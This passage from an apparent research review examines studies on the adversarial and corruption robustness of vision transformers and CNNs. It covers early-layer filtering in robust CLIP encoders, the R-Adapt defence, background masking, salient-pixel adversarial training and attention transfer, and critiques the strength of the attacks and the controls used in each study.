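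In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) provide some background on why early changes could matter so much. They followed 500 attacked images through a standard transformer. The class token was almost the same as for the clean image in the first three layers, then gradually diverged, and changed sharply in the last three. A small disturbance removed at the start therefore cannot grow. However, the attack aimed to change the final representation, so a large difference in the last layers was bound to appear.

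### A low-pass filter and a nearly constant first block

Nie and colleagues then examined the two parts that mattered. The embedding layer applies small learned filters to each patch. They used a Fourier transform to split each filter into spatial frequencies, then subtracted standard CLIP's frequency strengths from FARE's. FARE's filters responded more strongly to low frequencies and about the same or less strongly to high ones, so the layer had become something like a low-pass filter. The earlier frequency experiments on convolutional networks showed a similar shift, and AlexNet's first-layer filters also became smoother after adversarial training.

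In the robust encoders FARE and TeCoA, the first attention step produces nearly the same output whatever the picture shows. In the example maps, standard CLIP's class token drew on the outlines and textures of objects, while FARE's drew on bright white regions, often blank background. To measure this, Nie and colleagues compared the step's output for an all-white image with its output for 500 random photographs. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 for FARE and 0.37 for standard CLIP. In a second test with 300 photographs, outputs for two unrelated pictures had a similarity of 0.985 in FARE, 0.98 in TeCoA and 0.37 in standard CLIP.

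Nie and colleagues call this an input-insensitive attention pattern, but they measured the output, not the attention weights. The output is a weighted average of the patches' values, so it can stay constant either because the weights always select similar patches or because the values are nearly the same for every patch. For example, if two patches have values (10, 1) and (10, −1) and all the attention moves from the first to the second, the cosine similarity between the two outputs is still 99/101, or 0.98. The outputs can therefore be very similar even when attention moves freely around the picture.

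The evidence that attention moved to the background is a set of example maps. Nobody checked the shift against outlined objects across a whole dataset. The class token starts out identical for every image, so in the first layer it can only attend to patches that match a fixed pattern, and in FARE that pattern seems to be whiteness. First-layer attention is also weak evidence of what the network finally relies on, because each patch's own information bypasses the attention step and continues to the later blocks. Robust ResNets did depend more on backgrounds in tests with swapped scenes, but a first-layer map doesn't show that a transformer does too.

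Nie and colleagues calculated Shapley values to find out which heads matter. A head's Shapley value is the average change in performance when it joins each possible combination of the other heads. For instance, suppose head A alone gives 40% robust accuracy, head B alone gives 10%, and both together give 60%. A adds 40 points on its own and 50 when it joins B, so its value is 45 points, and B's is 15. The heads with the highest values focused on white regions, while the few that reduced robustness followed objects more closely. Nie and colleagues describe this as causal evidence. It is causal evidence that the high-value heads contribute to robustness, but they could do so because of properties other than their attention to white.

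Their explanation for the white regions is that small perturbations have a negligible relative effect on pixels near 255. The arithmetic gives this limited support. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can move a mid-grey value 4 steps in either direction but a fully white one only 4 steps down, which halves the range but leaves it far from negligible. Fully black pixels are limited in the same way because they can only move up, so if saturation were the whole reason, attention should fall on black regions just as readily.

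### R-Adapt

The two findings led Nie and colleagues to a defence called R-Adapt, which leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged and imitates both effects. First, a filter weakens high frequencies in the image before it enters the network. It multiplies a pattern at distance D from the lowest frequency by:

exp(−D² / (2 × 40²))

A pattern that repeats 40 times across the image keeps 61% of its strength, and one that repeats 80 times keeps 14%. The second change mixes the output h of the first attention step with a fixed list of numbers A, called the anchor:

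new output = α × A + β × h

The anchor can come from three sources. The version that needs no training uses standard CLIP's response to a white image, with α = 1.2 and β = −0.8. Another uses a robust encoder's response to the same image, with β = 0, which removes the original output. The third, R-Adapt+, starts from the white-image response and optimises the anchor on 2,000 attacked photographs, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

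Nie and colleagues tested the filter and the anchor separately, again with attacks at 4/255. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Defence | Caltech-256 | Food101 | EuroSAT (satellite images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1%, 0.0% | 90.8%, 0.0% | 54.8%, 0.0% |
| Anchor only | 88.3%, 44.2% | 84.1%, 16.3% | 42.2%, 1.8% |
| Filter only | 87.3%, 57.5% | 85.8%, 30.3% | 52.0%, 16.8% |
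| Both | 86.9%, 82.5% | 80.6%, 71.3% | 46.2%, 36.7% |

On Food101 the combination gains far more than the two changes' separate gains added together, so the second change seems to work best once the filter has removed some of the perturbation. The original attention step contributed a lot to clean accuracy on satellite images, where the anchor lowered it by over 12 points, but little on Caltech-256, where the anchor did not lower it. Bahador (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, likewise found that removing a single head from the first three layers of a transformer raised the error by only about 0.1% on average. That transformer was fine-tuned on computer-generated spectrograms (plots of frequency over time) of artificial chirps.

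These experiments support the idea that a stable first attention step helps against attacks, but not that looking at the background helps. When β = 0, the network discards whatever the first attention step collected, so the patches it attended to no longer matter, yet robust accuracy stays high. Nie and colleagues also report no anchor from a black or grey image, so the choice of white is untested. They suggest that the anchor forces later layers to rely on stable structure instead of local texture, but did not test this with, for example, cue-conflict images.

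### The strength of the attacks

The absolute robust accuracies in this study are probably too high. Nie and colleagues report that FARE loses only 3.4 points to attacks at 4/255, averaged over 16 datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues measured a loss of 28.7 points on 13 datasets with the same training budget. The lists of datasets differ, but they overlap heavily. Schlarmann and colleagues also used a second, targeted attack on every image, while the main results of Nie and colleagues, labelled AutoAttack, come from only one of its four attacks. Their averages at 4/255 were:

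| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under the attack labelled AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5% | 53.8% | 55.6% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

Plain PGD is usually the weaker attack, but it did more damage to all three versions of R-Adapt. Under PGD, R-Adapt+'s 4.4-point lead over FARE disappeared. Another warning sign is that some attacks hardly improved with a larger budget. Under one of them, raising the budget from 1/255 to 4/255 lowered R-Adapt+'s accuracy only from 60.3% to 59.4%.

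On ImageNet, R-Adapt+ has a reported robust accuracy of 64.0%, compared with 62.12% for the leading RobustBench model at the same budget. It would be surprising if a filter and 2,000 images outperformed years of full adversarial training. Since the robustness of earlier defences has been overestimated, a weak test seems more likely. Running the full AutoAttack would resolve much of the uncertainty.

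The doubts also apply to the layer-swapping figures, which come from the same kind of attack. The main finding still holds, because the same attacks reduced standard CLIP to 0%, so the swapped parts clearly made it harder to fool. It is uncertain how much harder, and whether the later blocks would matter more against a stronger attack. R-Adapt's higher clean accuracy is more certain because it doesn't depend on any attack.

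### Different layers, training and instruments

| | Gao and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Corruption training on blur or noise | Adversarial training (FARE and TeCoA) |
| Images used for training | 10,000 | 1.28 million |
| Test | Blurred and noisy images | Attacks, mostly at 4/255 |
| Layers where networks differed most | Middle to late | Embedding layer and first attention step |
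| Measurement of attention | Entropy in every layer | Output of the first attention step, and example maps |
| Intervention on the network | None | Swapped layers, an input filter and a fixed anchor |

The two methods can point to different layers without contradicting each other, because the logit lens shows where the right answer becomes readable and swapping shows which parts produce the gain. A better filter in the embedding layer could leave the probability of the right class unchanged until layer 8, because no earlier layer forms a clear prediction. Swapping the early layers of a blur-tuned network into the original would test this, and would be easy because the two have the same architecture.

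The two kinds of training may also affect different layers. An attack depends on fine patterns that an early filter can weaken, whereas blur removes fine detail before the image reaches the network. A low-pass filter can't restore that detail, so a network tuned on blur has to make better use of the remaining broad patterns, perhaps more in its later layers. This would fit the middle-to-late changes that Gao and colleagues saw, although neither study tested the explanation.

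The attention results can't be combined into a single direction of change either. A first attention step with constant output could have high or low entropy, depending on how many white patches the image contains. Nafez and colleagues found wider attention in the last layer, but this doesn't show how attention changes in the first.

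## Experiments that change attention directly

Some researchers have changed attention directly to test whether it causes robustness. R-Adapt uses a fixed attention pattern, although it also filters the image. Other groups have hidden or protected chosen regions of the training images, or added a loss term that acts on the self-attention weights.

### Heat maps of more robust students

Some recent evidence still consists only of heat map comparisons. Robustness distillation trains a compact network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger, adversarially trained teacher. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback step in which the student's predictions refine the teacher, which then continues to train the student. On CIFAR-100, this raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.80% to 28.19%, and its clean accuracy from 58.9% to 59.7%.

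The paper also shows Grad-CAM maps for a few attacked images, in which the CARD student's map covers the object more compactly than other students' maps and looks more like the teacher's. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with the gain in robustness, but they did not measure the overlap between maps and objects across the dataset. The training compares only output probabilities, so any change in the maps is a by-product. Robustness could also cause the more compact maps, because an attack that changes a weaker student's answer has already altered the features Grad-CAM uses to draw its map.

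### Classifying objects without their backgrounds

The simplest way to stop a network from using the background is to delete it. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, painted every background pixel black in training and testing. One dataset contained small crops of objects in ten categories, such as chairs, boats and cows, from MS-COCO, which includes outlines of the objects. The other contained German road signs in 43 categories, and a program estimated their outlines from colour and position.

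In one experiment, researchers trained VGG-19, a convolutional network, on whole images and on masked ones, using standard and adversarial training. They then attacked each trained network with ten-step PGD, using an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Training | Images | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Road signs, clean | Road signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whole | 79.5% | 2.3% | 98.0% | 18.7% |
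| Standard | Object only | 81.6% | 3.0% | 98.0% | 38.4% |
| Adversarial | Whole | 61.5% | 30.8% | 89.5% | 55.3% |
| Adversarial | Object only | 72.9% | 53.6% | 91.2% | 64.6% |

With adversarial training, removing the background raised robust accuracy by 22.8 points on objects and 9.3 points on road signs. (The paper's conclusion gives 1.7 points for road signs, which is the gain in clean accuracy.)

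However, the attacker could change any pixel of a whole image but only the object's pixels in a masked one. The object's pixels make up about 56% of the MS-COCO images and 25% of the road-sign images. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker who can change only a quarter of the pixels can shift a score only a quarter as far, if the weights are of similar size. The gain may therefore come from the attacker having fewer pixels to change, an explanation that Vaishnavi and colleagues raise. Attacking the whole-image networks on the object's pixels alone would have been a useful control. The black area also traces the object's outline, a clue to its class that the attacker can't alter.

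The result for standard training on MS-COCO is more informative about causation, because it shows that looking only at the object is not enough to make a network robust. This network had no background to look at, and the attacker could change only about half the pixels, yet accuracy fell from 81.6% to 3.0%.

### Protecting the salient pixels during training

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, steer training without hiding anything. Their method, SIP-AT, is adversarial training that leaves the most important parts of each image unperturbed:

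1. Compute a perturbation with PGD, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Take a map M that is 1 for every important colour value and 0 elsewhere.
3. Multiply the perturbation by 1 − M, which removes it from the important values.
4. Train on the resulting image.

The map comes from the input gradient of another, adversarially trained network. It marks the smallest set of values that accounts for at least half of the gradient's total size. If four values have gradients of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the map protects the first two. For a dataset of 200 bird species, Redgrave and Czajka also tried human-drawn outlines of the birds.

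At test time, the attacker may change every pixel, so the comparison is fairer than the one with masked images. Redgrave and Czajka repeated every experiment five times and used AutoAttack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results and includes PART, an earlier method that also uses a map of important regions.

| Network | Training | Clean | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
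| ResNet-18 | Ordinary adversarial | 74.4% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 28.4% |
| ResNet-18 | PART | 80.0% | 70.3% | 58.8% | 34.9% |
| ResNet-18 | SIP-AT | 82.3% | 72.4% | 60.2% | 35.1% |
| WideResNet-34 | Ordinary adversarial | 83.9% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| WideResNet-34 | PART | 78.5% | 68.7% | 57.2% | 33.8% |
| WideResNet-34 | SIP-AT | 86.1% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |

SIP-AT raised clean accuracy on both networks. At the largest budget, it raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 6.7 points but lowered WideResNet's by 9.0 points. On CIFAR-100, it lowered robust accuracy at that budget for both networks.

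The baseline for the ResNet-18 gain is also weak. In the CARD experiments, Li and colleagues report 82.5% clean accuracy and 48.0% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training at the same budget. Its robust accuracy is 13 points higher than the SIP-AT network's, and its clean accuracy is about the same.

PART does nearly the opposite of SIP-AT, so it serves as an unplanned control. It keeps the full perturbation on important regions and weakens it elsewhere. Yet the two methods gave ResNet-18 almost the same robust accuracy at 8/255, so the location of the perturbations probably doesn't explain the gain. Both methods may help because they perturb the training images less than ordinary adversarial training does.

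The bird experiments also suggest that weaker perturbations are responsible. Redgrave and Czajka included friendly adversarial training, which needs no map and uses perturbations just strong enough to cause an error. With ResNet-50 and an attack budget of 4/255, it reached 20.9% robust accuracy, compared with 19.6% for SIP-AT with human outlines and 13.4% for ordinary adversarial training. It also beat SIP-AT with human outlines at every other budget and on a second network.

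Redgrave and Czajka did not measure where the trained networks look. Their stated aim was to let networks learn fragile but useful details of the object, which ordinary adversarial training removes. Learning these details would explain both the higher clean accuracy and the steeper fall under strong attacks. If SIP-AT does make networks rely more on the protected regions, that greater reliance came with less robustness in the WideResNet result.

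### Training on images with decisive regions weakened

A network might also fail because it relies on too few regions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, give the example of a network that recognises swans only by the head, and gets them wrong when something hides it. Their method, SS-CA, finds the regions a decision depends on and weakens them in extra training images:

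1. Choose a rival category at random from those with high scores, for example "coot" for a photograph of a goose.
2. Divide the image into regions, and remove the one whose removal most favours the rival. Repeat until the answer changes or the search reaches its limit.
3. In the original image, replace the selected regions with a mixture of blurred, low-frequency and average-colour content.
4. Keep the new image only if it reduces the network's lead for the right category without changing the answer.
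5. Train on the original and the new image, both with the original label.

In the main test of corruption robustness, which used CLIP's image encoder on 100 ImageNet categories, SS-CA made the classifier more accurate but not much less sensitive to corruption. Accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 72.76% with conventional training to 76.72% with SS-CA. Clean accuracy also rose, from 89.50% to 92.74%, so the accuracy lost to noise shrank only from 16.7 percentage points to 16.0. The loss grew from 1.6 points to 2.8 for blur and from 4.7 to 5.4 for contrast.

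Changes in self-attention can't have contributed to the gain in this experiment, because Chen and colleagues froze the CLIP encoder and trained only a linear layer on top of it. The self-attention maps for each image were therefore the same before and after training. The linear layer may have learned to use evidence from more regions, but the researchers didn't test for this.

It is also unclear whether choosing the right regions matters much. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories, accuracy was 60.9% with conventional training, 62.6% when SS-CA selected the regions but did not use the mixed filling, and 68.0% with the filling. The filling therefore made more difference than the selection. Chen and colleagues did not try the same filling on randomly chosen regions, which would show how much of the gain comes from training on partly blurred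 images.

### Spreading attention over more patches

The masking experiment assumes that a network is safer when it looks at less of the image. Nafez and colleagues argue that a transformer is harder to attack when each patch draws on many others. Besides the correlation between wide attention and robustness that they found in brain scans, they tested the idea by adding a term to the loss of their adversarially trained anomaly detector. For n patches, the term is:

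R = 1 / (sum of all attention weights that are no larger than 1/n)

With four patches, the threshold is 0.25. If one output's weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the three weights below the threshold add up to 0.3 and R is 3.3. If the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, R is 1.7. If all four weights are equal, R is 1. Reducing R therefore spreads attention out. The detector applies the term to its last layer.

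The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Weight of the spreading term | Industrial products, clean | Industrial products, attacked | Brain scans, clean | Brain scans, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.3% | 60.7% | 95.2% | 72.0% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 71.1% | 94.3% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 70.1% | 92.8% | 81.2% |
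| 5 | 80.1% | 64.1% | 82.5% | 73.2% |

Adding the term at a weight of 1 raised the score under attack by about 10 points on industrial products and 9 on brain scans, and lowered the score on clean images by about 1 point. At a weight of 5, most of the gain disappeared, which Nafez and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

This is the best evidence that changing self-attention can make a network more robust, because the detectors' losses differ in only one term. But according to the paper's formulas, the attack used in training maximises the whole loss, including the new term, so the detectors also trained on different perturbations. The comparison also doesn't report how far attention spread at each weight of that term. And finding a scratch on a metal part is a different task from naming an animal, since a detector may need to compare each patch with the rest of the image.

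If an output is a weighted average of patch values with fixed weights, spreading attention over more patches helps against l2 attacks but not against l-infinity attacks, as in the linear model of objects and backgrounds. The scores in the table come from l-infinity attacks. But real attacks can also change the weights, so wide attention may still help by making it harder to redirect the network to the wrong patch.

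Wide attention and a focus on the object can both be useful, since a network can use many patches that all lie on the object. A network can also be robust with either narrow or wide attention, according to the theory of Zhang, Ding and colleagues.

### Five formulas for self-attention

Researchers can also intervene by changing the formula that turns similarities into attention weights. In *Your Attention Matters*, Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five formulas in small vision transformers: softmax (the usual choice), doubly stochastic, sigmoid, linear and cosine attention. Softmax makes the weights each patch assigns sum to one. Doubly stochastic attention also requires the weights each patch receives to sum to one, so no patch can attract most of the attention.

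The paper's title mentions noise, but Gaussian noise did not produce much difference between the formulas, so the researchers switched to fog. These are the results for the two best formulas after training on clean images:

| Dataset | Softmax, clean | Softmax, fog | Doubly stochastic, clean | Doubly stochastic, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 33.5% | 59.2% | 29.0% |
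| Imagenette | 77.0% | 63.0% | 75.3% | 63.5% |

In networks trained on foggy images, doubly stochastic attention was 2.5 points more accurate than softmax on foggy CIFAR-10 images and 2.2 points more accurate on foggy Imagenette images, but 3.5 points less accurate on foggy CIFAR-100 images. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues call doubly stochastic attention the most robust formula because it usually kept the largest share of its clean accuracy.

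Differences this small mean little when each result comes from a single training run. The networks also differ in size because the researchers tuned them separately for each formula. On Imagenette, the doubly stochastic network's layers were twice as wide as the softmax network's. Linear attention scored 1% on CIFAR-10 after training on fog, far below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests a failed training run rather than a weakness in what the network attends to. For Gaussian noise, the choice of formula probably made little difference.

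### Students that copy a teacher's attention

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, gave networks another network's attention without its other features. The teacher was a small vision transformer that had learned to fill in missing patches of photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. Ponnock trained three kinds of student with the same architecture, three runs of each:

- Scratch students started with random weights and learned from the labels.
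- Fine-tuned students started with the teacher's weights and learned from the labels.
- Copying students started with random weights and learned from the labels, but their loss also penalised any difference between their self-attention maps and the teacher's, in every layer and head.

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With t_j as the teacher's weight on element j and s_j as the student's, it is:

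KL = Σ t_j × ln(t_j / s_j)

If the teacher's weights on two patches are 0.5 and 0.5 and the student's are 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02 nats. If the student's weights are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 1.6 nats. On new images, the average divergence from the teacher was 0.017 nats for the copying students, 1.65 for the fine-tuned students and 2.15 for the scratch students. The copying students reproduced the teacher's attention almost exactly, while fine-tuning changed it a great deal.

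Ponnock tested robustness on four sets of naturally varied images: photographs chosen for being hard to classify, artistic renditions, sketches, and newly collected ordinary photographs. The main measure was accuracy on these sets divided by accuracy on the usual test photographs of the same categories. If the teacher's attention accounted for its robustness, the students that copied that attention should have matched the fine-tuned ones.

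At first, the copying students kept 44% to 48% of their accuracy, compared with 49% to 50% for the fine-tuned students. A stopping rule had ended each run when clean accuracy seemed to have levelled off. Ponnock then repeated the copying runs without the rule, for the full 300 passes through the data.

| Copying run | Stopped after | Gap to fine-tuned student when stopped | Gap after 300 passes |
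|---|---|---|---|
| First | 145 passes | 5.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Second | 220 passes | 3.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Third | 290 passes | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |

The gap nearly closed while the copied attention stayed the same. In the run Ponnock followed most closely, one measure of the attention maps' structure had settled by pass 24, but robustness was still rising near the end. So the right attention was not enough to make a student robust, and the later gain came from some other change. Ponnock thinks the student's features improved, but inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not measure the features.

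After full training, the copying students and the fine-tuned students were almost equally robust to natural changes, although the copying students' attention was narrower. Its entropy was 3.61 nats, the same as an even spread over 37 elements, compared with 4.14 nats, or 63 elements, for the fine-tuned students.

One comparison in Ponnock's results is more favourable to attention. The scratch students kept about 42% of their accuracy. The first copying student kept 44% when the stopping rule ended its training, even though its clean accuracy was lower than theirs (82.5% against about 85%). After full training, all three copying students kept about 49%. Copying the teacher's attention may have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because a transformer calculates its attention weights from the features of its patches, and a student that must match the teacher's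 maps in every layer also has to learn some similar features.

The advantage over scratch training did not extend to common corruptions. On ImageNet-C, the fully trained copying students kept about 71% of their accuracy, compared with 72% for a scratch student and 75% for a fine-tuned one. Ponnock tested only one scratch student and one fine-tuned student on this set, so the order could change with more runs.

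### Making the copied attention more diverse

In some transformers, most patches attend to the same few others, and earlier work had linked this redundancy to poor robustness. Ponnock also changed the copied attention by adding a redundancy penalty to the copying students' loss, at four strengths. The strongest penalty lowered redundancy from 0.468 to 0.444, a change about half as large as the difference between the copying and fine-tuned students.

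Average robustness at each strength differed by −0.6 to +0.8 points from that of copying students with similar clean accuracy, with no trend across strengths. But with only three runs at each strength, the 95% intervals extended 2.6 to 7.7 points either side of these average differences, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a point or two.

The intervention was also narrow. It hardly changed attention entropy, and even at its strongest it left the students' maps about as close to the teacher's as before, at a distance of 0.014 nats, so it is not a strong test of whether attention matters. The penalty also pushed redundancy only downward, away from the fine-tuned students' higher value.

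These results come from small transformers, one teacher and 100 categories. Ponnock did not use adversarial training or attack any of the students, so the experiments can't rule out that attention contributes to adversarial robustness. A more direct test would be to train students on clean images to copy the attention of an adversarially trained teacher, and then attack the students.
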